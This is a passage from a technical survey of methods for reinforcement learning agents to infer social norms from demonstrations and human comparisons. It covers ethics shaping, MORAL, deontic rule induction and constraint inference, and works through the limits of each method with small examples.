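The penalty is meant to discourage actions such as cutting into a queue, and the bonus to encourage actions such as stopping for an injured person. The designer sets their strengths, c_n and c_p, separately. With example thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, the robot receives a penalty of 2.4c_n for crossing the lawn and a bonus of 2.4c_p for going round. Once the robot crosses less than 5% of the time, ethics shaping stops adding either one unless the robot drifts back to crossing more often.

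The two thresholds are meant to filter out people's goals. At a fork where some walkers head for the station and others for the café, neither branch should be rare enough for a penalty or common enough for a bonus. At the edge of the lawn, people walk around it wherever they are going, so the thresholds should pick up that norm.

The formula for the human policy undermines this filter, though. If 52 of 100 people turn towards the station and 48 towards the café, the difference of four gives the station odds of 19⁴, or about 130,000 to 1. The method would then reward the robot for heading to the station and penalise it for heading to the café. Plain frequencies, 52% and 48%, would fit a crowd with different destinations better than a formula that assumes one best action per state.

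### Babies, cats and the elderly

Wu and Lin tested the method in three simulations using SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning. All of the "human" data came from software that followed ethical rules.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It earns 20 points for the milk and loses 1 for every other step. There are 16 babies in the room, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the task reward. The robot can choose among 48,620 shortest routes of 18 steps each, so it has many ways to be considerate without losing task reward. The synthetic people walked at random, except that with 95% probability they avoided quiet babies and comforted any crying baby next to them.

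With ethics shaping, the robot stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than it did without, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the synthetic people, who helped only those they happened to come across. Reinforcement learning passes the value of a bonus back to earlier steps, so the robot could plan a route towards a baby some distance away.

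In the other two simulations, the agent drives a car that is faster than the surrounding traffic. It can keep straight or move one lane left or right, and it loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In Driving and Avoiding, injured cats lie in some lanes, and the synthetic drivers prioritized avoiding cats over avoiding other cars. Shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in collisions or task reward. In Driving and Rescuing, the agent has to reach confused elderly people to pick them up, which is harder because the car must be in one particular lane. The shaped agent rescued many more people and collided about as often as it did without shaping, but it earned slightly less task reward because it changed lanes more.

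Wu and Lin report each algorithm's results from the best settings they found. The more serious limitation is that these simulations barely test whether the method can separate norms from goals. The walkers in the milk room wandered at random, so they had no goals to filter out. Besides following the norm, the drivers aimed to avoid collisions, which was also the agent's task.

### When most people are wrong

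The simulations also cannot test the assumption that most behaviour is ethical, because the researchers built the ethics into the data. To see why the assumption matters, suppose that 70 of 100 drivers exceed the speed limit. The formula above gives speeding a probability near 1 in the human policy, so the agent receives a penalty for keeping to the limit. With plain frequencies and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, neither speeding nor keeping to the limit triggers a bonus or penalty, and the agent's choice depends on the task reward for arriving early. If 95 drivers speed, the agent receives a bonus for speeding under either calculation.

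Wu and Lin recommend collecting data from people with diverse goals to keep unethical biases out. Mixing such data cancels out the goals that differ between people, but any goal they share remains along with the norms. This would not help on a road where commuters, couriers and tourists all save time by speeding.

When demonstrators share the same incentives, they can predictably commit the same wrongs. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a shop that sells a trinket for $30 to an agent that values it at $60. Buying the trinket is worth 30 points. Stealing it is worth 60 points, minus a 100-point punishment if the agent is caught, so stealing is the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is below 30%. A learner that watches customers in that situation will learn to steal.

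The method can also punish harmless actions for being rare. Imagine a building with steps and a ramp, where nearly everyone takes the steps. The probability of using the ramp falls below τ_n, and a robot on wheels pays a penalty for using the only entrance it can manage. People have no objection to the ramp, they just seldom need it. Adding "has wheels" to the description of the state would help only if the recordings included people with wheelchairs or prams. (A state with no recordings at all causes no such trouble. All the counts are equal, so no action reaches either threshold.)

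### Holding the task fixed

Norms are easier to separate from goals if the designer knows what the demonstrators were trying to do. In the courier example, crossing the lawn was worth 10 on the task and the detour was worth 7. The couriers took the detour, so something other than the task must have outweighed the 3-point difference. It could be a penalty of 4 for crossing the grass, a penalty of 40, or a café on the detour worth 5.

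In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) work out when a learner can separate norms from task goals. They assume that a person maximises θ + R, where R is a known task reward and θ is an unknown reward that the person applies to every task. For a driver, R might reward parallel parking, while θ might reward courtesy, such as not boxing in other cars. They show that a learner cannot identify θ by watching a single task, however long it watches.

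If the learner can set the task rewards itself, however, it can find θ by binary search. Suppose a courier goes round a lawn when offered 2 points for crossing it, but crosses when offered 6. The learner tries values in between until it closes in on 4, which is how many points following the norm is worth to that courier. Each demonstration halves the remaining range, so ten of them narrow it about a thousandfold. When the learner has to take tasks as they come, Amin and colleagues can only guarantee a limit on the number of tasks in which it makes a significant mistake. It may never learn θ if, for example, every task is the same, because it can keep copying the demonstration without finding out the reason for it.

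Amin and colleagues' result assumes that people adopt the announced task reward as their own and act optimally on the sum of that reward and θ, the reward they bring to every task. Real couriers may not care about the points. θ also includes more than norms. Amin and colleagues list health and financial well-being alongside moral and legal principles, and if a courier wants coffee on every trip, that preference will be part of θ too. Varying the tasks removes the task goals from the data, but removing private aims also requires data from a variety of people.

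*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the variety of tasks can matter. (Glazer's team is not the Glazier team that built the later orchestrators.) The demonstrators were software agents controlling a simulated robot arm, and the "norm" was to move the tip of the arm at a set speed. The learner was given the task reward and had to learn the rest of the reward. It trained a discriminator, a network that distinguishes the demonstrators' moves from the agent's, and used its output as the missing reward while the agent learned to make its moves harder to tell apart from the demonstrators'.

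With a single task, the learned reward soon steered the agent to the right speed during training, but it did not describe the norm. A new agent trained from scratch on the finished reward did not learn to move at that speed, even on the same task, and the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one.

With demonstrations of one task with five different targets, new agents reached 82–93% of the set speed on that task but only 20–50% on other tasks. When Glazer and colleagues used six tasks with five targets each, the correlation rose to 0.88. On a task that the norm model had not seen, a new agent averaged a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the demonstrator and 0.32 for an agent with only the task reward. The new agent still completed the task 98.9% of the time.

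The same study supports keeping the known task reward separate. A version that learned one total reward for each task averaged a speed of 0.11 and succeeded only 67.5% of the time, even though it had demonstrations of the test task itself. However, a speed setting is much simpler than courtesy because it applies at every moment and does not depend on anyone else.

The designer often doesn't know the demonstrators' task reward. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) infers the total reward and splits it at the same time, attributing as much of it as possible to the task and treating the rest as the constraint. The separation depends heavily on the task features, which the designer has to choose by hand. If the designer doesn't list the café as a task feature, the demonstrators' wish for coffee ends up in the constraint and looks like a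 norm.

*Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) also splits demonstrated reward, but its goal is for an agent to pick up a new task from a few demonstrations. The method learns one component that related tasks have in common and another that measures how far the agent has strayed from expert behaviour. It is not designed to separate norms from general skill, such as how to grip a mug, because that goal doesn't depend on which of these the common component contains.

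### Obligations instead of rewards

Another option is to learn explicit rules instead of a norm reward. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated an orchard where agents eat apples and a polluted river slows regrowth. Each agent has its own interests, but the learner assumes that they all follow the same rules. It calculates how the others would act under a candidate rule and raises its belief in rules that explain what they do. For example, an agent that leaves apples uneaten in someone else's territory is acting against its own interest, which suggests a rule.

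The learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. When five rules were in force, it found 83% of them, far faster than methods that learn from trial and error. But only 32% of the rules it adopted were in force. Some of the errors were near-duplicates of real rules. Others came from regularities in the environment. For example, the agents kept the river clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% polluted, and concluded that moving was then forbidden. The learner also tended to miss the rule that farmers must pay their cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which it took as a sign that there was no such rule.

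In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little use a stricter and simpler procedure. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a state, that action is obligatory there. If demonstrators differ, all the actions they took are permitted. Any action that no demonstrator took is forbidden. The agent then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

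The rules in Scheutz and Little's simulated supermarket include bans on shoplifting, colliding with other shoppers, standing too close to them and blocking the exit. The demonstrators were agents trained with a 50-point penalty for each violation. For the errand of fetching a basket, Scheutz and Little recorded 1,000 demonstrations and found a single obligatory action in 278 of the 349 positions where the agent had to choose a move. The new agent completed the errand almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary Q-learning agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. The new agent also broke no rules, even while learning, because it could only repeat moves that rule-abiding agents had made, and moves in this simulation always succeed. If moves could fail, the agent might end up in a state that no demonstrator had visited, where it would have no permitted move.

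Most of the 278 obligations are not norms in any ordinary sense. Shoppers have no duty to turn left at the cereal shelf, for example, but the demonstrators took efficient routes and the procedure recorded their efficient moves as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one and a "forbidden" action a poor one.

One procedure that writes norms as explicit rules looks for broader obligations by comparing what changed between the places that different shoppers all visited. From two complete shopping trips with different lists, it concluded that an agent must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Only paying is a norm; the other steps are part of shopping, as a third shopper who came in only to ask for directions would have shown. An explicit rule is easier to inspect than a number, but separating the norm from the goal still requires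 demonstrators with different goals.

The procedure handles the ramp better than ethics shaping does, because it permits using the ramp if even one person does. But it also permits littering if one person litters. On the road full of speeding drivers, it would permit both speeding and keeping to the limit, as long as at least one driver did each. Even a correctly learned rule can be too rigid. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz argue that a strict reading of a norm often misses its point, and they think neither logical nor data-driven approaches have addressed this problem.

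### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues make a separate argument for explicit rules. They object that inverse reinforcement learning cannot capture norms that extend over time, because its rewards normally depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their example, an agent moves between three states and always passes through the middle one. It must go on to the third state if it came from the first, and back to the first if it came from the third, so the right action in the middle state alternates. But for any reward of the usual kind, some policy that always takes the same action in the middle state is optimal. That policy breaks the norms on half of its visits, and choosing at random does no better on average.

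Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, give a more realistic example. A robot should care for a patient from the moment the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent. The patient signals each change only once, and the robot's state description does not record earlier signals. Kasenberg et al. ran a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on simulated demonstrations of the correct behaviour. In each of 500 trials, the resulting policy was wrong in 30–70% of time steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the patient wanted.

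An ordinary reward works if the state also records whether consent is in force. Kasenberg and colleagues agree, but argue that the designer would already have to know the norm to know what the agent should remember. Recording the agent's entire history would cover every norm, but no state would occur twice, so the agent could not generalise. They acknowledge that a method could learn what to remember together with the reward.

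*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) takes up that possibility. A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks which stage the agent has reached and gives different rewards at different stages. The method infers one from optimal behaviour without observing the rewards or the stages. The consent norm would need only two stages. The objection therefore applies to rewards without memory, and learned rewards can have memory. However, a reward machine fitted to shoppers' behaviour would not separate paying from fetching a basket.

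For ethics shaping, Wu and Lin instead suggest keeping a queue of recent observations for each state, so that the human policy changes as people's behaviour does. This would let an agent drop a norm that people no longer follow. It would not help the care robot, whose norm stays the same while the right action depends on the patient's last signal.

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer to search for a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until", that the demonstrators satisfy much better than random behaviour would. A formula can express the consent norm exactly, but they concede that their search would take a long time to find it. They also applied the search to demonstrators that had no norms and only maximised random rewards on a small grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent following the inferred "norm" earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.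 They see this as a strength, because the method can predict behaviour without information about what drives it. It is a drawback for a designer who wants to separate norms from goals, because the search inferred norms from demonstrators that were only pursuing goals.

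## How can human comparisons set the balance between several norms and a task?

A separate norm reward still needs a trade-off weight, and the agent's behaviour can be very sensitive to it, as it was in Pac-Man. *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Peschl, 2021) set the weight by hand in a simulated burning warehouse. The agent earned task reward for time spent on one square, which could stand for calling the fire brigade, but none for picking up the lost workers who wandered around the building. The method learned a norm reward from ten demonstrations of picking up workers while neglecting the square, and at the same time trained one policy on a weighted sum of the two rewards. With a weight of 0.1 on the norm reward, the agent picked up workers and also spent time on the square.

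*Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021) found that only a narrow range of task weights worked in a later version of the warehouse. With a weight of about 0.2, the agent saved every worker and spent the rest of its time on the task. At 0.15 or less it spent far less time on the task, and at 0.25 or more it left workers behind. Even a slightly different set of demonstrations could change the scale of the learned reward, and the weight would then have to be searched for again.

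MORAL (multi-objective reinforced active learning) instead gets the weights for the norms and the task from a person's preferences. The person compares pairs of episodes and says which they prefer, and the method infers the weights that would explain their answers. Peschl and colleagues also designed it for several demonstrators who disagree, whereas the original warehouse method assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent.

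### From demonstrators to one reward

MORAL begins by running adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) once for each demonstrator. AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator alongside a discriminator, like the one in Glazer and colleagues' robot-arm study. The discriminator gives the probability that a move came from the demonstrator as

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

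where π is the current policy and f is a learned function. Training raises f for moves that the demonstrator makes more often than the policy does. The policy meanwhile trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which works out as f − log π. Once the policy has caught up with the demonstrator, f is kept as the norm reward. It is a neural-network version of the maximum-entropy reward, so nobody has to list features such as "ghosts eaten" in advance.

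With k demonstrators, this gives k norm rewards. The designer's task reward joins them in a vector:

r(s, a) = (r_task(s, a), f₁(s, a), …, f_k(s, a))

A weight vector w has one entry for each reward, and the agent's total reward is the weighted sum w·r. MORAL doesn't commit to a single w. It keeps a probability distribution over possible weight vectors, which at the start treats all non-negative vectors of length at most one as equally likely. Then it repeats three steps:

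1. It averages the weights over the distribution and trains the policy on the resulting reward for a while.
2. It picks two episodes from the agent's recent experience and asks the person which is better.
3. It updates the distribution to fit the answer.

The answers therefore guide a single policy during training, whereas policy orchestration trained two policies and let the user set the weight between them.

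### One answer, worked through

The update uses the Bradley-Terry model. The score of an episode τ is now w·r(τ), where r(τ) is the vector of its total rewards. P(τᵢ preferred to τⱼ | w) is the probability that a person with weights w prefers τᵢ to τⱼ.

Suppose there are two norm rewards, one learned from a demonstrator who helps people and the other from a demonstrator who cleans up. For simplicity, suppose there are only two possible weightings, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and they are equally likely. The agent shows the person one episode that scores (3, 0) and another that scores (0, 3).

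Under the weights (0.8, 0.2), the helping episode is worth 2.4 and the cleaning episode 0.6. A person with those weights would choose the cleaning episode with probability 1/(1 + e^1.8), about 0.14. Under (0.2, 0.8), the values swap and the probability is about 0.86. The person chooses cleaning. Bayes' rule multiplies each weighting's prior probability, 0.5, by the probability of this answer under that weighting, then rescales the results to sum to one. The probability of (0.2, 0.8) rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. The average weights move from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.29, 0.71), and the agent trains with these until the next question.

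The size of this step depends on the scale of the rewards. If both norm rewards were ten times larger, the same answer would raise the probability from 0.5 to above 0.99999, and a single slip by the person would practically rule out the correct weighting. AIRL makes this a real risk, because the scale of its rewards is arbitrary. Peschl found, for example, that it produced larger values when it had fewer demonstrations. MORAL therefore divides each norm reward by the size of the return that its own imitating policy earns:

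f̄ᵢ(s, a) = f ᵢ(s, a) / |J(πᵢ)|

AIRL has already trained the imitating policy πᵢ, so this takes almost no extra computation. Every imitator now has a return of 1 or −1 on its own norm reward. In the example, one answer comparing episodes that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) would raise the probability only to 0.65, so later answers can still correct it.

The division doesn't apply to the task reward, whose units the designer still chooses. But a wrong scale matters less here than when weights are set by hand. If one norm reward comes out half as large as it should, the person keeps choosing episodes that do well on it, and its weight grows relative to the others.

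### Choosing the question

People have limited patience, so MORAL looks for questions with informative answers. It searches for the pair of episodes that maximises

min( E_w[1 − P(τᵢ preferred to τⱼ | w)], E_w[1 − P(τⱼ preferred to τᵢ | w)] )

where E_w is the average over the current distribution of weights. Each expression measures how much of the distribution one of the two possible answers would remove. Taking the smaller of the two guarantees that the question removes at least that much, whatever the person says. A choice between (3, 3) and (0, 0) scores only 0.05, because everyone is expected to prefer the first episode. The choice between (3, 0) and (0, 3) scores 0.5.

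Taken literally, the formula can give its highest score to a question whose answer would carry no information. The two expressions always add up to one, so the highest possible score is 0.5, and two identical episodes also reach it. Peschl and colleagues simplified the update by replacing the Bradley-Terry probability with min(1, exp(w·(r(τᵢ) − r(τⱼ)))). If the search uses this version too, identical episodes score 0 and the example pair scores 0.42. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. By that measure, the example question is expected to provide 0.41 bits out of a possible 1, and a question about identical episodes provides none.

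Searching all possible pairs would take too long, so MORAL samples pairs from the episodes that the agent produces in training and keeps the best one. This means its questions can only cover things the agent already does. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025), which treats a similar problem theoretically, assumes that the policies being compared differ from each other in every direction of the reward space. If every episode helps the same number of people, for example, comparing them can't reveal how much helping matters.

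### What the trained policy resembles

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about the policy that results. Let the weights be non-negative and add up to one, and let every reward come from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Then the policy that maximises the weighted reward plus an entropy bonus (which favours varied behaviour) is

π* = argmin over π of Σᵢ wᵢ D_KL( π(τ) ‖ pᵢ(τ) )

Here pᵢ is the distribution of episodes that the model attributes to demonstrator i, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which ethics shaping also used. The proof starts from the logarithm of pᵢ, which is the demonstrator's total reward minus a constant, leaving aside the dynamics. Each divergence is therefore the expected log-probability of the agent's actions, minus the expected reward, plus that constant. Up to a constant, the weighted sum of the divergences is the weighted reward plus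 the entropy bonus, with both signs reversed.

Peschl's thesis adds that the distribution with the smallest weighted divergence is a geometric mean, proportional to p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × …. Suppose one demonstrator helps in 89% of episodes, cleans in 10% and breaks a vase in 1%, while the other cleans in 89%, helps in 10% and also breaks a vase in 1%. With equal weights, the geometric mean gives 49% helping, 49% cleaning and about 1.6% breaking a vase, which is the highest breakage rate any weights can produce.

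The equal mixture breaks vases more often when the demonstrators disagree more strongly. If each does the other's job in only 0.1% of episodes, and breaks a vase in 1% as before, the mixture breaks a vase in 14%. Each demonstrator's main job is one the other almost never does, so the mixture gives both jobs little weight, and an accident that both occasionally have becomes relatively likely.

The theorem doesn't cover a hand-written task reward. When the reward vector includes one, Peschl and colleagues interpret the method as maximising the task reward minus a penalty for straying from the demonstrators, where the person's answers set the size of the penalty. They also gave the entropy bonus a weight of 0.25 in their experiments, while the theorem assumes 1, so the theorem describes an idealised version of the agents they trained.

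### Saving people and fighting a fire

In the Emergency experiment, the agent shares a 6-by-6 grid with six lost people and has 75 steps. The task reward is 0.1 for each step on the square with the fire extinguisher, and nothing for helping anyone. Peschl and colleagues learned the norm reward from 50 demonstrations by an agent they had trained to save as many people as possible. A program compared episodes in place of a person. It chose the episode in which the agent saved more people or, if the numbers were equal, spent more time at the extinguisher.

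With 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 of the 6 people on average and fought the fire for 40.08 steps. During training it first learned to save people and then to fight the fire as well. With ten answers it still saved people reliably but spent less time on the fire, and with five it focused mainly on the people.

The researchers compared these results with Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone. It used 1,000 answers and twice as much training. The resulting agent saved almost as many people (5.62) but fought the fire for only 12.32 steps.

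The comparison is uneven because MORAL also had the 50 demonstrations and the true task reward, while the preference-only method had to learn from the answers that the extinguisher mattered. Under this answering rule, it could learn that only from pairs that saved equal numbers of people. Peschl advises care in interpreting the result, and presents MORAL as a more flexible method that needs more kinds of supervision. Because AIRL is hard to scale up, Peschl also expects the preference-only method to do better, given enough answers, on norms that involve complicated sequences of actions.

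### Demonstrators who disagree

The larger experiment, Delivery, gives the agent 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid, which is too few to finish everything. The agent can deliver packages to 12 places, help 12 people and clean 12 tiles. There are also eight vases, which break if the agent steps on them. The task reward is one point per delivery. One simulated demonstrator helped people, the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. Each supplied 1,000 demonstrations, which would be a lot for a person to provide.

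In each run, the simulated person had a target mix of the three activities and preferred whichever episode came closer to it. This preference depended only on proportions, so one of each was as good as five of each, and the incentive to work hard had to come from the rewards. Peschl and colleagues tried every combination of targets from 1 to 3, with 25 questions per run. Most agents ended up close to their targets. One agent with a target of 1:2:3 for helping, delivering and cleaning did them roughly 3, 5 and 7 times per episode. Neither demonstrator had shown anything like these mixtures, so the method did more than choose which one to imitate.

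No one explicitly told the agents to avoid breaking vases. They broke more as the weight on deliveries rose, because the delivery reward ignores vases. Some agents still delivered a fair number of packages and broke few vases. When Peschl left out the task reward and combined only the two norm rewards, breakages stayed close to zero for every target. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for helping and cleaning did slightly more of both but broke many more vases. The demonstrations thus conveyed a norm that the designer hadn't written down, though the agents followed it less well when they also had to make deliveries.

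Peschl and colleagues ran the preference-only method here too, with 5,000 answers. The simulated person's original rule ignored vases, so they replaced it with one that favoured episodes resembling MORAL's results, which became the target for the preference-only method. That method came fairly close on the main activities but, in two of the three settings tested, did not learn to spare the vases. The researchers suspect this was because episodes with few breakages rarely came up for comparison.

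### Bad questions and bad answers

In Delivery, with more than ten questions, the agents strayed less than half as far from their target mix when the questions were chosen as when they were drawn at random. With very few questions, random ones worked better. Peschl explains that a well-chosen question removes a large part of the distribution on one side, which can pull the average away from the right weights until later questions trim the other sides. Adding more random questions helped much less, and 50 gave worse results than 25. An agent that has settled into a routine produces similar episodes, so the two in a random pair often differ little.

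To imitate human error, the researchers replaced some answers with random ones. Replacing 10% made the agents' mixes clearly less accurate, and replacing more did less additional harm. Even with 30% random answers, chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a person who never notices the vases makes the same error every time, and more questions won't correct it.

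Peschl and colleagues also tested deliberately bad answers. They trained an agent on the two norm rewards without the task reward, and had the simulated person always prefer the episode with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both demonstrators had avoided vases, so both norm rewards discouraged breaking them, and the answers could only change their relative weights.

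This protection holds only if every reward in the vector leads to safe behaviour when used alone. The delivery reward does not, so the protection is lost once the agent is also rewarded for deliveries, which is the situation MORAL was built for. The weights must also be non-negative, because negative weights on both norm rewards would reward the agent for breaking vases. MORAL rules out negative weights from the start, but people's answers may not fit that assumption. *REMOR* (2025) used people's choices between reviews to fit the reward weights for a language model that writes peer reviews. Some weights came out negative, and the researchers had to constrain them.

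The same property limits what honest people can do. Their comparisons set the balance between the demonstrated norms but can't add a norm that all the demonstrators ignored. If both demonstrators drove too fast, a careful person who preferred the slower episode every time would at best get an agent that drives like the slower demonstrator.

### Comparisons by real people

Software produced all the demonstrations and answers in the MORAL experiments, and Peschl and colleagues expect human feedback to be less consistent. Small later studies tested parts of the approach with people.

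Tung and colleagues recruited 25 people on a university campus to teach two simulated robots by comparing routes, with six comparisons per task. One robot carried coffee across a cluttered table and was supposed to keep away from the electronics, while the other delivered food and was supposed to avoid asphalt roads. The researchers measured how well the learned reward correlated with the one they had assigned.

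| Source of the routes compared | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the current average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The figures are medians. The policy trained on average weights did worst, and it is the closest of the three to what MORAL uses to generate questions. CRED samples several very different weightings from its current distribution, finds the best route under each, and asks about the most informative pair. It also changes the environment to make the question more informative. For example, a parcel robot could ask about an imaginary park where the detour is gravel instead of paving, to learn whether someone dislikes grass or likes smooth paths. Participants found CRED's questions easier to answer and reported less mental effort, though its lead over random routes in the table task was not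 statistically significant.

This is a reason for caution about MORAL, but it doesn't settle how well MORAL works. MORAL searches through many training episodes for each question, and six questions are far fewer than 25. The robots in the study also used features that the researchers had picked, such as path length and type of surface, while MORAL uses learned rewards. Because the researchers told the participants which preference to express, the study shows how well each method recovers a preference that is already clear, and people who have to weigh a neighbour's lawn against a late parcel may not have a clear preference.

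*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) drops the demonstrations. It learns a separate reward from each teacher's comparisons and keeps updating it while the agent trains. It trains several policies with different weights, and each person picks the one they like best. In tests with scripted teachers, LEMUR outperformed MORAL on simulated robots. On a hopping robot, MORAL's returns rose until the middle of training and then steadily fell. Adikari and colleagues attribute the fall to MORAL's fixed norm rewards, which become unreliable when the agent's behaviour moves away from the demonstrations.

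That diagnosis is plausible, but the scoring also favoured LEMUR. Each teacher's score came from the policy that suited that teacher best, and LEMUR had six policies while MORAL had a single compromise policy. Compared with another method that also had six, LEMUR covered clearly more of the possible trade-offs in only one of four environments.

Adikari and colleagues also tried LEMUR with human answers, acting as the two teachers themselves. One teacher preferred fast running and the other calm, low-effort movement. Each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes, and LEMUR produced a policy with a gait between the two. The comparisons are therefore quick to make, at least for people who know the method and have a written instruction to follow. MORAL needs fewer answers, only 25, because the demonstrations have already supplied the rewards and it just has to learn how to weigh them.

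### Whose answers count

MORAL can learn from any number of demonstrators, but a single person's answers set the weights. If that person doesn't care about a demonstrator's norm, that demonstrator's weight can end up near zero. Peschl acknowledges that the final balance has to come from "some expert (or through a voting mechanism)", and the experiments include no vote.

The thesis relates the method to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under certain assumptions, a policy is Pareto-optimal for a group of people exactly when it maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. Peschl notes that these assumptions are strong, since they include a convex set of achievable trade-offs and a shared understanding of how the environment works. Even where they hold, the theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. For example, an agent that spends almost all its time cleaning and one that divides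 its time equally may both be Pareto-optimal.

Pooling several people's answers would cause the same problem as with the judges who disagreed about the lawn, because MORAL's update assumes that all the answers come from one weight vector. If half the people hold the weights (0.8, 0.2) and half hold (0.2, 0.8), MORAL's estimate would narrow around equal weights, even though nobody holds them.

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each comparison a stated weighting of the objectives, and the teacher picks the episode that is better under it, so the method doesn't need to infer anyone's weights. The trained policy takes the weights as an input, so one agent can serve people with different priorities. A scripted teacher can answer such questions easily, but it is strange to ask a person which robot behaved better if politeness counted for 70% and speed for 30%.

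Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask more natural questions. Each member of a society says which of two episodes better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which they prefer overall. The method assumes that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. It groups people with similar weights and learns a policy for each group.

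In a simulated fire service with 15 members and five different weightings, the method found four or five groups, whose weights matched about 97% of the members' choices. In a driving simulation with 28 members and 14 weightings, it found four to six groups and matched about 91%. Each member was a program with fixed weights, so the tests don't show whether real people form such distinct groups. Separate policies are of little use when everyone shares the same robot, for example when some people in a park mind a delivery robot crossing the lawn and others don't.

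An agent can also adjust the balance after training. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent with several trained policies that cover different trade-offs. It starts with a default policy and switches to another when the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, suggest that something is wrong. The proposal has not been tested experimentally. Harland and colleagues point out that the agent can correct itself only after it has misbehaved, and that it may then need to explain itself or make amends to the user.

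*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) uses feedback in plain language instead of facial expressions. A user comments on how the robot moves, and the system turns the comment into weights for an already trained policy on objectives such as speed and distance from people. Commenting is much easier for the user than comparing episodes, and the balance can differ between a crowded room and an empty corridor.

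Both designs give control to the user, who may not be the person a norm protects. The owner of a parcel robot may be delighted that it crossed the lawn, while the gardener who has to repair the grass isn't there to show disapproval. MORAL has the same problem if the owner answers the questions. The gardener may have provided a demonstration, but the owner's answers determine how much weight it gets.

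## How are unstated prohibitions inferred when the task reward is known?

MORAL gives every norm a weight, so a large enough delivery reward can still outweigh the norm against breaking vases. Some norms fit better as constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the example of a self-driving car, where banning collisions with pedestrians is more natural than setting a penalty for each one. But a designer can't write down a rule they never thought of. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers such rules from demonstrations, assuming that the designer already knows the demonstrators' task reward.

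Demonstrators who give up reward, such as couriers who lose points by going round a lawn, may be following a rule against the faster route. Scobee and Sastry credit Chou and colleagues (2018) with turning this idea into a search. The search samples trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones. Any place that these trajectories pass through and the demonstrations avoid may be off limits. The search can produce many candidate prohibitions, and it has no principled way to rank them.

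### From a detour to a prohibition

Scobee and Sastry rank the candidates by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They start from the maximum-entropy formula. A constraint C removes the trajectories that violate it, and the remaining ones share the probability:

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C) if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that obey C. The probability of N independent demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities. If they all obey C, this is

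P(D | C) = exp(R(τ₁) + … + R(τ_N)) / Z(C)^N

The known reward fixes the numerator, so the choice of constraint affects only Z(C). The most likely constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible without ruling out any demonstration. It does this by removing the trajectories that an unconstrained agent would have been most likely to take.

Suppose a shortcut across a lawn has a return of −2 and the detour has a return of −4 because it takes longer. An unconstrained agent takes the detour with probability exp(−4) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)), or about 0.12, so the probability of five recorded detours in a row is about 0.12⁵, or 0.000024. If a rule forbids the lawn, the detour is the only route left, and the probability of the same five recordings rises to 1, which is about 40,000 times as high.

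The strength of this evidence depends on how much reward the couriers gave up. If the detour's return were −2.1, an unconstrained agent would take it 48% of the time, and the prohibition would make five detours only about 41 times as likely. If a sixth courier cuts across the lawn, the recordings have zero probability under the prohibition, and the method has to drop the prohibition no matter how many couriers took the detour. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, whereas ethics shaping only needed most people to behave well.

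### Adding one prohibition at a time

A real environment has many possible prohibitions. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers bans on a single state, action or feature, such as grass. It adds the ban that removes the most probability, recalculates how an agent would behave under it, and repeats. This greedy procedure may miss the best set of bans, but the set it finds always removes at least 63% of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

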